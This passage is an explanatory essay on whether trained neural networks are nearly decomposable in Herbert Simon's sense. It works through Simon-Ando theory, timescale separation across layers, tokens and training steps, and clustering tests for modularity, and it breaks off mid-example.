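# Modularity and Timescale Separation in Neural Networks: Can a Trained Model Be Understood Part by Part?

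## What is near-decomposability, and how would it help us understand a network?

A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts themselves interact weakly, but not negligibly, with each other. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used this idea to explain how people can understand companies, economies and large molecules despite their many interacting pieces. If trained neural networks are also nearly decomposable, a researcher can study one part alone and expect the findings to hold when that part is back in the network. Otherwise, the findings may apply only to the isolated part.

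An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function whose graph is not a straight line (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights, measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the measuring and shifting many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

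Large language models are networks that continue a text. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, a design that keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, while feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately.

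Interpretability research tries to explain how a network like this arrives at its outputs. A researcher can read every weight and record every activation, but the network is still hard to understand because there are so many of them and each one affects many others. Simon described this difficulty in complex systems long before interpretability researchers faced it. He wrote that the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to infer what the whole does.

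Near-decomposability would make the inference easier by reducing the number of interactions to describe. In a system of 1,000 variables, a full account of how each variable affects each of the others is a matrix of a million numbers. If the variables fall into ten nearly decomposable parts of 100 variables each, describing the interactions within one part takes 10,000 numbers, and all ten parts take 100,000. The interactions between parts take about 100 more if a single number can summarize each part. A researcher can also study the parts one at a time, without having to keep all 100,000 numbers in mind at once.

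### Simon's building

Simon illustrates near-decomposability with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building is at one temperature.

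We can write the heat flows as a matrix in which the entry for cubicles $i$ and $j$ is the rate at which heat passes between them per degree of temperature difference. This rate is their coupling. In any system, the coupling between two variables is how strongly a change in one changes the other. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large entries all fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number $\epsilon$.

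Simon drew two propositions from this structure. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the other parts' short-run behavior. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to describe how the building changes from then on. The mean temperature of a room is then an aggregate variable, a summary of everything about the room that affects the other rooms.

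The long-run proposition matters most for understanding the whole system. Parts must interact to form a whole, but Simon argues that they can do so without the details of one part mattering to another. For example, a chemist studying how two large molecules interact does not usually track how each nucleus in one acts on each nucleus in the other.

Simon thought this pattern was common. Covalent bonds, which hold a molecule together, have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that link one molecule to another. Small physical units also vibrate internally much faster than the larger units they make up. Simon was more tentative about people. He thought it "probably true" that small groups in an organisation have faster dynamics than large ones, and his evidence was the general belief that more senior executives plan further ahead.

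### Two rooms, with numbers

An example small enough to solve by hand illustrates the two propositions. A building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The coupling is 1 per hour between the two cubicles in each room and 0.01 per hour between any two cubicles in different rooms.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
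| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature of cubicle A1 changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA_1}{dt} = (A_2 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_1 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_2 - A_1),$$

and A2 has an equation of the same form. Subtract the one from the other and the terms in $B_1$ and $B_2$ cancel. What remains is an equation for the gap $g = A_1 - A_2$ alone, $dg/dt = -2.02\,g$. The gap inside room B obeys the same equation. If one instead averages the two cubicles of each room and subtracts the averages, the difference $D$ between the room means obeys $dD/dt = -0.04\,D$.

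A quantity that decays at rate $r$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-rt}$ in time $t$. Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size, is $1/r$. The time constant is half an hour for the gaps inside the rooms and 25 hours for the difference between the rooms. Timescale separation means a large difference between the rates of two groups of variables, and here the rates differ by a factor of about 50.

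Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in room B at 20 and 0. The room means are 20 and 10, and the cubicles in each room differ by 20 degrees. After two hours, the cubicles in each room are nearly the same temperature, differing by $20e^{-4.04}$, or about 0.35 degrees, but the room means still differ by $10e^{-0.08}$, or about 9.2 degrees.

We can check short-run independence by repeating the two-hour calculation with the wall between the rooms completely sealed. The internal gap is then 0.37 degrees instead of 0.35, and room A's mean is 20 degrees instead of 19.6. Ignoring room B therefore still gives quite a good prediction for room A after two hours, but a very bad one after four days, when both rooms are close to 15 degrees.

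The long-run proposition is exact in this building, and at all times, because every cubicle of A exchanges heat equally with every cubicle of B. Most systems are not coupled so evenly. Suppose the only contact between the rooms is a single door between A2 and B1, with a coupling of 0.04 so that the total coupling between the rooms stays the same. At the start A2 is at 10 degrees and B1 at 20, so heat flows into room A even though A is warmer on average. Anyone who knew only the two means would get the direction wrong. After about twenty minutes, the temperatures inside the rooms have evened out enough for the flow to reverse, and after another hour or two the means predict it well. An aggregate variable is a good summary only once the part it describes has settled, which is why Simon tied aggregates to the long run.

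All of this depends on the wall keeping the coupling between the rooms weak. The next table gives the rates when that coupling is stronger, with the coupling inside each room kept at 1.

| Coupling between rooms | Decay rate of gaps inside a room | Decay rate of the difference between rooms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

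At a coupling of 0.5 the rates are 3 and 2, which are too close to separate usefully. With the weak wall and a tolerance of one degree, the gaps inside the rooms fall below the tolerance after an hour and a half, but the difference between the rooms does not shrink by one degree until about an hour later. During that hour, the rooms have settled but have not noticeably affected each other. With a coupling of 0.5, the difference between the rooms shrinks by a degree in about three minutes, when the gaps inside them are still 17 degrees, so an observer could not finish studying the rooms separately before having to study the whole building.

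Many weak links can also have as much effect as one strong one. Suppose the building has a hundred rooms, still with two cubicles each, and every cubicle is linked to every other, with couplings of 1 within rooms and 0.01 between them. Each cubicle now has 198 weak links, which add up to 1.98, nearly double the strength of its one strong link. The rates become 3.98 inside the rooms and 2 between them. The separation is nearly gone, even though every entry outside the blocks is as small as before. This is surely the more realistic worry for a network with thousands of neurons in a layer, and it means that counting weak connections tells us little unless we also add up their strengths.

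### What the theorem requires

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, supplied the mathematics behind the two propositions a year before Simon's essay. Their result usually goes by the name of the Simon-Ando theorem. It concerns systems in which the next state is a matrix times the present state, $x(t+1) = A\,x(t)$. As Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, restate it, one writes the matrix as

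$$A = A^{*} + \epsilon C,$$

where $A^{*}$ has nonzero entries only in blocks along the diagonal, $C$ is any matrix of the same size, and $\epsilon$ is small. So the dynamics must be linear, the coefficients must stay fixed over time, and every variable must belong to exactly one block. The coupling between blocks must also be weak enough, and "enough" takes some care to define.

*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) describes near-decomposability for Markov chains, where $x$ lists the probabilities that a random walker is in each state. For any standard of accuracy, there is a bound on the coupling between blocks and a time $T$ such that, whenever the coupling stays below the bound, two approximations hold to that standard. Up to time $T$, each block can be computed as though the others did not exist. At all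 times, the total probability in each block follows a much smaller system with one number per block. After $T$, the probabilities of individual states can also be recovered by multiplying each block's total by that block's fixed profile.

The two rooms show why this works. The state of a linear system is a sum of patterns, each of which decays at its own rate. With the wall sealed, the two internal gaps decay at rate 2 and the two room means do not decay. A slightly leaky wall shifts the rates only slightly. The gaps' rates rise from 2 to 2.02. The means recombine into the building's overall average, whose rate stays at 0, and the difference between the rooms, whose rate rises to 0.04. A small leak cannot raise a rate from 0 to near 2, so the rates remain in two clusters, with as many slow patterns as there are rooms. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same behaviour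 for random walks, using powers of the matrix. As the power increases, the rows inside each diagonal block soon become identical, which means that the walker's starting place within the block no longer matters. Much later, all the rows of the matrix agree, and the starting block no longer matters either.

Shpak and colleagues also point out that decomposability and aggregability are separate properties, which hold over different periods. At first the blocks evolve independently, but they have not settled, so summaries of them cannot yet describe the system. Once they have settled, and while they are still independent, one can both separate and summarise them. Later the weak links have a noticeable effect, and the blocks are no longer independent, but the summaries still describe the system. A researcher who finds that part of a system is isolated therefore cannot assume that a summary describes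 it well, or vice versa.

How weak the coupling between blocks must be depends on what happens inside them. Yu and colleagues show this with a walker moving among four states in two blocks. One state in the first block has a small chance $\delta$ per step of sending the walker to the second block, and its neighbour has none. If the walker moves between these two neighbours much more rarely than it crosses, the block has no time to settle. For example, the chance per step might be 0.01 for crossing, which is weak coupling by any ordinary standard, but only 0.0001 for moving within either block. After 300 steps, a walker that began in the state linked to the second block has crossed with a probability above 90%, while a walker that began in the neighbouring state has crossed with a probability of about 2%. The summary is identical for both walkers because they began in the same block, so it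 is useless for forecasting whether they will cross.

The strength of the coupling between blocks matters relative to how fast the blocks settle internally, and in the original theorem the slowest block sets the limit for the whole system. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the size of the error depends on the largest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves, including how close each one is to splitting into smaller blocks. Examining only a part's connections to the rest of the system is therefore not enough to establish that the part can be studied separately.

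### Fast inside is a different claim from fast

Simon's claim about speed is that each part settles quickly within itself, while parts affect one another slowly. This can be true even when all the parts are identical. People often confuse it with the claim that some parts are faster than others, which Simon's argument doesn't require.

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides, by some stated measure, into parts whose variables affect each other strongly but affect variables in other parts only weakly. Timescale separation means that some processes in the system run much faster than others. In a nearly decomposable system, modularity produces timescale separation, but either can occur without the other.

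A system can be perfectly modular without a wide separation between fast and slow changes. Two identical rooms with a perfectly sealed wall between them are completely separate modules, and neither is faster than the other. If the building loses no heat, it still has the kind of separation Simon described, because temperature differences within each room decay while the rooms' mean temperatures stay constant. If each cubicle also loses heat to the outdoors at a rate of 10 per hour, the rooms remain uncoupled, but the differences within them now decay at a rate of 12 per hour and the means at a rate of 10, so neither is slow.

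Removing the dividing wall gives the opposite case. Four cubicles now stand in one open room, each with a coupling of 1 to each of the others, and each loses heat to the outdoors at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Temperature differences between cubicles decay at rate 4.01 and the average temperature decays at rate 0.01. The ratio is about 400, a far larger separation than in the two-room building. But there are no modules, because all pairs of cubicles interact equally and any division into groups would be arbitrary. The slow variable is the average temperature, which depends equally on all four cubicles.

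A difference in speed between parts can even mislead. Suppose the coupling is 10 between the cubicles in room A, and 0.1 both between the cubicles in room B and between every pair across the wall. The temperature difference between A's cubicles decays at rate 20.2 and the one between B's cubicles at 0.4, so an observer would see a fast half and a slow half, with rates that differ by a factor of about fifty. But the difference between the rooms' mean temperatures also decays at 0.4. Room B is not a part in Simon's sense, because heat passes from its cubicles to room A as readily as it passes between them.

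Whether a system looks modular also depends on the variables used to describe it. In this symmetrical building, the gap inside A, the gap inside B, the difference between the two rooms' means and the overall average evolve independently at any strength of coupling. Described by these variables, the two rooms form four perfect modules even when the wall is gone. Engineers simplify large linear systems by describing them with combined patterns like these and keeping only the dominant ones. But Yu and colleagues point out that each pattern generally mixes all the original variables, which makes it hard to interpret and hides how those variables were connected. The cubicles are the obvious variables in a building, but it is much less obvious whether to describe a network by its neurons, groups of neurons or combinations of their activations, so any claim that a network is modular should include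 the variables as well as the measure used.

### How rare the property is, and whether it survives nonlinearity

Simon conceded that near-decomposability is a strong condition on a matrix. The systems that meet it are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, and a smaller $\epsilon$ leaves even fewer. For the earlier system of 1,000 variables to have ten parts of 100, the entries that link variables in different parts must all be small, and these make up 900,000 of the matrix's million entries.

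Simon replied that the systems we meet in nature are not a random sample of the conceivable ones. He held that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rarer in practice. His parable of the watchmakers gave an evolutionary reason to expect this, since large structures are quicker to build from stable subassemblies. But he also acknowledged that if some complex systems are not nearly decomposable, we may largely fail to observe or understand them. The world would then seem full of nearly decomposable systems because those are the ones we can make sense of. He did not settle which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to neural networks. Researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to isolate, so it would be rash to infer that most of a network consists of such mechanisms. Gradient descent also differs from natural selection, so applying the evolutionary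 argument to networks would take further work.

Nonlinearity is a harder objection because the theorem's proof relies on patterns that each decay at a fixed rate and add up, and only linear systems have such patterns. Shpak and colleagues, who wanted to use the theorem on evolving populations, note that their criteria hold only for linear systems. They had to change variables to remove a nonlinear term before they could apply the criteria, and this change works for organisms with one set of chromosomes but not for those with two. Neural networks are nonlinear by design, because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single matrix.

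Close to an equilibrium, many nonlinear systems behave like linear ones, up to a change of variables. Yu and colleagues relied on this when they studied a standard test model of a power grid, made of three copies of a 24-node network with a few extra links. When they replaced one of the three natural components with a single summary state and reran the full nonlinear simulation, the rest of the grid behaved much as before. When they did the same with a component from an arbitrary division of the grid, the results were badly wrong. This is encouraging, though the conditions were favourable, because the grid was near its synchronised state and the starting values already matched within each component, so the components didn't need time to settle. A language model that moves between unrelated texts has no obvious equilibrium to stay near.

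There are also proofs for some nonlinear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, proved similar results for the long-run behaviour of a class of nonlinear equations that describe prices in an economy. Linearity is therefore not strictly necessary, but this class is narrow.

The most general reply comes from Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*. They replace linearity with a condition called contraction, which means that two copies of a module started in different states and given the same inputs approach each other exponentially fast. A cooling cup of coffee meets this condition, but a light switch doesn't, because it stays where somebody left it. If the modules contract, and the reduced system of slow variables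 does too, the whole system behaves approximately as the sum of its parts when the coupling is below a critical strength. Bousquet and Slotine give explicit bounds on the error, which shrinks in proportion to the coupling.

The example is again a building, this time with two floors of two rooms and heat flows that are not proportional to the temperature difference. Each room exchanges heat with the other room on its floor and with one room on the other floor. Between one such pair of rooms, an air conditioner with mixed-up thermostats drives the temperatures apart. The critical coupling is $\sqrt{2}/7$, or about 0.20. In simulations at half that value, the building behaved as the simplified description predicted. At two and a half times the value, it had several possible resting states, which the simplified description had not predicted, and at five times the value it was often unstable.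 The formula guarantees good behaviour below the critical value but doesn't predict what happens above it, so a system somewhat above it might still be well behaved.

In a large network where modules nest inside modules, they expect the required separations to multiply. With a critical value of 0.2 at each of three levels, the slowest processes would have to be about 125 times slower than the fastest. They also qualify what Simon meant by "aggregate". Weak coupling ensures that a module affects the others through its settled state, with quick fluctuations averaged out over time, but a single number such as a mean temperature can summarize that state only if the links between modules are also few or simple in form. A module could influence the others slowly and weakly and still pass on a hundred different quantities, in which case a one-number summary would omit most of its influence.

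Simon's argument can still apply to a nonlinear system, but nonlinearity changes what one has to check. For a linear system with fixed coefficients, one matrix is enough to determine whether the system is nearly decomposable. In a neural network, the couplings vary with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has no influence on later layers whenever its sum is negative, and an attention layer recalculates for each text how strongly one token's vector affects another's. Two parts of a transformer might therefore be nearly independent on one text and strongly coupled on the next. One has to specify which inputs a measurement of coupling covers, and test for contraction, since training doesn't guarantee it. Both tests also need a counterpart to the hours in Simon's building, because a decay rate has to be measured per unit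 of something.

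## What changes over time in a neural network?

A neural network's activations change from layer to layer and from token to token, and its weights change from one training step to the next. It therefore has no single counterpart to the hours in Simon's building. To call part of a network "fast", we have to choose whether to count layers, tokens or training steps. We will call each of these indexes a clock.

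Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives a transformer three clocks, each with its own update rule. The first counts layers within one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}).$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ holds the residual stream of every token after $\ell$ layers, and $f^{\ell}$ is what the next layer adds to it. The second clock counts tokens as the model writes:

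$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/T\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n,\, y_{n+1}).$$

The context $s_n$ is the text so far, and $z(s_n)$ is a list of scores, one for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the model draws a token at random from them, and the token joins the context. A higher temperature $T$ gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The third clock counts training steps:

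$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t P_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error on the batch of examples $B_t$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size. The factor $P_t$ rescales the gradient, except in plain gradient descent, where it leaves the gradient unchanged.

Recurrent networks, an older design, read a sequence one item at a time and use the same map $F$ to update a hidden state $h$ at every step: $h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))$, where $u(t)$ is the current input. Farid notes that the layer clock and the token clock coincide in such a network.

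The Simon-Ando theorem assumes a linear rule with fixed coefficients and a fixed list of variables. Its long-run half also assumes enough steps for the parts to settle. No clock fully meets all of these conditions, but some come much closer than others.

| Process | What changes | Same rule at every step? | Fixed list of variables? | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Hidden state | Yes, apart from the input | Yes | As many as the input has |
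| Forward pass | Residual stream | No, each layer has its own weights | Yes | About 6 to 100 |
| Generation | Context | Yes | No, it grows by a token each step | Until the text ends |
| Training | Weights | No, batches and learning rates change | Yes | Many thousands |

### Recurrent networks fit best

Suppose the input to a recurrent network stays constant and the network has a fixed point, a state that the map sends to itself. Close to that point the map is nearly linear. If $h(t)$ now stands for a small disturbance, measured from the fixed point, then

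$$h(t+1) = W\,h(t),$$

where each entry of $W$ is the change in one unit's next value per unit of change in another unit's present value. The theorem's own equation has this form.

Some disturbances only change in size when $W$ acts on them. They lie along the eigenvectors of $W$, and the factor by which each one changes is an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue has size $r$, then after $k$ steps the disturbance has shrunk by $r^k = e^{k \ln r}$, so its time constant is

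$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln r}.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 steps, 0.9 gives about 9.5, and 0.5 gives about 1.4. A negative or complex eigenvalue makes the disturbance flip sign or oscillate as it shrinks, but only the eigenvalue's magnitude affects the time constant. If any eigenvalue has a magnitude greater than 1, the fixed point is unstable and the formula no longer describes a decay.

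Four units in two pairs are enough to reproduce Simon's pattern. Suppose each unit's next value is 0.7 times its own value, plus 0.28 times its partner's, plus 0.005 times each of the two values in the other pair. The difference between the units in a pair then has eigenvalue 0.42, the difference between the pairs' means has 0.97, and the overall mean has 0.99. The time constants are about 1.2, 33 and 100 steps, so the units in each pair reach nearly equal values within a few steps, and the pairs then affect each other slowly through their means.

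But weak coupling doesn't guarantee slow variables, as with the rooms that lost heat to the outdoors. A network has slow variables only if its weights produce eigenvalues near 1. If we replace 0.7 with 0.3 and 0.28 with 0.1, the links between the pairs are as small as before, but the eigenvalues become 0.2, 0.39 and 0.41, and every disturbance is nearly gone after five steps.

A connection in a network can also run in only one direction, unlike heat flow through a wall. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with a weight of 10, B does not feed A, and each unit keeps half of its own value at each step. A disturbance of size 1 in A adds 10 to B at the next step, and the effect on B does not fall below 1 until the eighth step. Yet both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that a disturbance fades within a few steps. Eigenvalues give the eventual rate of decay, and they can badly understate how large the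 effects of a disturbance become first.

Researchers have used this kind of analysis on trained recurrent networks with some success. Farid cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative add up the evidence along a line attractor, a line of states on which the network stays put between inputs. The eigenvalue along such a line is close to 1. In some state-space models, a newer family of sequence models, the eigenvalues are themselves parameters, so researchers can read the time constants directly from the weights. In others, such as Mamba, the transition depends on the input, so the coefficients vary again.

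### The forward pass ends before anything need settle

A transformer's layers each have their own weights, so a disturbance passes through a sequence of different matrices instead of powers of one matrix, and there is no shared eigenvalue to put into the formula. The disturbance also has few layers in which to decay. Even if every layer shrank it at the same rate, with a time constant of 100 layers, a 12-layer model would remove only about 11% of it. And since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a disturbance there stays at full size unless some layer responds to it.

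One can still ask how much a small disturbance grows or shrinks between one layer and another. Farid uses a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which for $K$ layers is

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma_{\max}\big(J_K \cdots J_2 J_1\big).$$

Each $J$ is a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at the current activations. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the product of these matrices stretches any disturbance. Unlike an eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\max}$ includes temporary growth like that in unit B.

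Farid computed it at several points in the training of two small open language models, Pythia-70M (six layers) and Pythia-160M (twelve layers), using eight 16-token prompts. At the end of training, the exponent of the whole stack was about 1.1 per layer in the smaller model and 0.58 in the larger one. Over twelve layers, an exponent of 0.58 means a stretch of about 1,000 times in the direction that stretches most, though part of this comes from growth in the residual stream itself.

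Individual layers stretched disturbances much more than the whole stack did, because the direction that each layer stretched most mostly didn't line up with the next layer's. If those directions had lined up in Pythia-160M, the total stretch would have exceeded ten trillion. Adding up the sensitivities of separate layers would therefore greatly overestimate the model's sensitivity. The measurements also count against assuming contraction, the condition under which Bousquet and Slotine extended Simon's argument to nonlinear systems, since at least some nearby states move apart. They don't show whether a disturbance in one group of neurons stays there, because the exponent covers all the variables at once.

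An idealised transformer shows something like Simon's two stages. Geshkovski and colleagues, whose proofs Farid reviews, studied simplified attention in which the tokens' vectors attract one another as depth increases. The vectors can gather into several clusters, which then take exponentially long to merge. Real models behave differently. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Farid measured how closely the tokens' vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over twelve layers, as the theory predicts, but in the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Looped models, which apply one block of layers many times, would have the fixed rule that the theorem requires, but their long-run behaviour is still an open question.

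### Generation has a state that keeps growing

While a model generates text, its weights are fixed, so the same rule applies at every step. But its state includes the context, which gains a token each time and can never return to an earlier value, so strictly speaking it has no fixed point. An early token's influence also need not fade, and how long it lasts depends on the text. In a recurrent network, that influence has to survive every intermediate update of the hidden state, but a transformer's attention layers can take information directly from the first token when the model is generating the thousandth.

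Statements about the recent past still make sense, and repetition loops are the clearest case. When Farid had GPT-2 always choose the most probable token, 37 of 40 prompts ended in a phrase that repeated without end. The final activations then settled into a cycle. Their average distance from the activations one repetition earlier fell from 51% of their size in the first repetition to 1.3% in the twelfth, then stayed near 1% because the context was still growing. The model's preference for the repeated tokens also levelled off, with a time constant of three to four repetitions. This is a true settling time, measured in tokens, but it occurs when the model is failing. For ordinary text, Farid lists the rate at which small errors grow during generation as an open problem.

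### Training is driven from outside

Near a minimum of the error, plain gradient descent multiplies a disturbance to the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the error in that direction. The time constant is about 100 steps when $\eta\lambda = 0.01$ and about 1.4 steps when $\eta\lambda = 0.5$, so the disturbance fades faster in the more sharply curved direction. When $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the factor is below $-1$, and the disturbance changes sign and grows at each step.

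Simon's argument would suit this setting well if the curvature were constant, but it changes during training. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then to stay there. Farid checked this on a transformer with a single block, using every example at every step to remove the noise of random batches. In all 144 runs that didn't diverge, the largest curvature ended between 1.00 and 1.21 times that threshold, and no run settled at a fixed point. In 26 runs examined more closely, the median angle between the steepest directions at consecutive steps was 86 degrees, nearly a right angle, so the "fast variables" change from one step to the next. In large models, random batches and a changing learning rate complicate this further.

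A researcher can still measure the curvature at one step and predict how a small change to the weights will behave over the next few steps. Researchers can also average out the rapid oscillation, and Farid cites equations for the resulting path of the weights that predict the error curves of real networks. These equations describe the slow movement of the weights as a whole, but they don't divide the network into parts.

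### Frozen weights

In a deployed model whose weights are fixed, the activations still change at every layer and every token, so the timescales of weights and activations are completely separate. During training they are only partly separate, because each step changes the network by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Farid therefore treats the weights as the slow variable, and the forward pass and generation as fast processes that run while the weights stay fixed.

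Interpretability researchers can treat a trained model as a fixed object because its weights no longer change. They can run the same prompt twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute the difference to that change. Their results also stay true of that model, whereas results about a model still in training may go out of date, some sooner than others. In Pythia-70M, for example, the exponent for the whole stack hardly moved after step 4,000 of 143,000, while the exponents of the individual layers were still rising at the end.

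But frozen weights are no evidence that a network has separable parts. A network with random weights, in which every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, can be frozen too. It then has a wide separation of timescales between its weights and its activations, but no modules. The weights are not a part that interacts weakly with the rest, because they determine how strongly the activations affect one another.

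### Learning from the prompt, and training on the output

According to Farid, two effects blur the line between the fast clocks and the slow one. The first is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In a simple case one can see how. Suppose the prompt gives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and asks for the $y$ that goes with a new number $x_q$. One way to answer is to fit a weight $w$ by gradient descent on $\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2$. Starting from $w = 0$, a single step gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction is

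$$w\,x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

A linear attention layer, which leaves out the softmax, computes a sum of this form. It compares the new token with each earlier one, here through the product $x_i x_q$, multiplies the earlier token's value, here $y_i$, by the result, and adds up these terms. One layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

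With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the successive values of $w$ are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The error halves at each layer, so this learning has a time constant of about 1.4 layers, while the network's trained weights do not change. The result shows what linear attention can do on regression problems, but not that large language models learn from prompts by the same procedure. Whether or not they do, a part of a frozen network may function differently after different prompts, so a description of that part has to include the prompts used to test it.

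The second effect runs the other way, from generated text to the weights, and occurs when developers train a model on text that a model wrote. In the studies Farid reviews, repeatedly training a model on its own output makes the rarer kinds of text disappear, and whether later versions stay close to the original model depends on the share of human-written data in each round. Farid describes the succession of model versions as a fourth clock, much slower than the others. Any single version is as easy to study as before, but an analysis of it may not apply to the next.

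### Models that update their weights during use

Some research models give up frozen weights altogether. *Memory for Large Language Models (2026)* names Titans and TTT-E2E as designs that change some of their parameters while processing a text. The idea goes back to "fast weights", temporary weights that sit beside the slow, trained ones. Chae (2025), in *Recursive Dynamics in Fast-Weights Homeostatic Reentry Networks*, built a toy version with about 1.5 million parameters. Its trained matrices stay fixed during use, while two small matrices follow rules of the form

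$$U_t = (1-\alpha)\,U_{t-1} + \alpha\, q_t,$$

where $q_t$ comes from the current token. An old entry shrinks by $1-\alpha$ per token, so the eigenvalue formula applies directly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the memory would have a time constant of about 9.5 tokens.

The most general proposal comes from Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, most of them at Google. They rank the components of a model by update frequency, the number of times a component changes per data point. On this scale an ordinary transformer in use has only the two extremes, with a frequency of infinity for attention, which computes its result afresh from the whole context, and zero for the feed-forward layers. They propose to fill in the range between them with a chain of feed-forward blocks, in which block $\ell$ changes its weights only once every $C^{(\ell)}$ steps:

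$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta_t\, g_t & \text{if } C^{(\ell)} \text{ divides } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $g_t$ is the error signal, for example the gradient, at step $t$. If three blocks had intervals of 16, 512 and 16,384 tokens, over a text of 1,000 tokens the first would change 62 times, the second once and the third never. A model called Hope uses such a chain. Behrouz and colleagues also suggest starting the blocks from the feed-forward layers of an existing transformer, so the method need not be limited to models trained from scratch.

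In such a model, whether the weights can be treated as frozen depends on the block and the length of text. A finding about the first block might stop holding after 16 tokens, while one about the third could hold for longer than a book chapter. Behrouz and colleagues argue that there is no clear border between training and use. In many current designs, though, what the model learns from a text disappears when that text is removed. A researcher can then treat the changing weights as activations and study the starting weights and the update rule, which stay fixed. This approach works less well once changes carry over from one text to the next, as they are meant to in continual learning. Behrouz and colleagues describe today's language models as largely static after deployment, so for now the problem mostly concerns experimental models.

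Here engineers choose the timescales, but the fast and slow blocks in the chained design are still not separate parts. Each block takes the previous block's output as its input, so updating one block alters what every later block receives from the next token on, even if the later blocks' own weights have not changed. Behrouz and colleagues also want knowledge to pass between the levels, so that a fast block can recover forgotten knowledge from a slower one. In another version, the blocks run in parallel on the same input, and only their outputs are combined. Updating one block then leaves the inputs to the others in that layer unchanged, but it still alters the combined output that the next layer receives.

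## How can we tell whether a part can be studied on its own?

A direct check of near-decomposability would measure how strongly each variable in a network affects every other one, on every kind of input the network will receive. A language model has too many variables for that, so researchers use easier tests. They cluster the weights, record what a part responds to, remove the part, or replace its output with something simpler. The evidence gets stronger in roughly that order, and a part that passes one test can still fail the next.

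### Clustering the weights

Clustering needs nothing but the weights. A researcher treats each neuron as a node in a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the edge between two neurons, and looks for groups with strong edges inside and weak edges between them. A standard score for such a division is the physicist Mark Newman's modularity, $Q$. It is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if edges linked nodes at random and every node kept its number of edges:

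$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of edge ends at that group's nodes. For a weighted graph, these counts become sums of edge weights.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has seven edges, of which three lie inside each triangle. Two nodes of each triangle have two edges and the third has three, so $d_c = 7$. With each triangle as a group,

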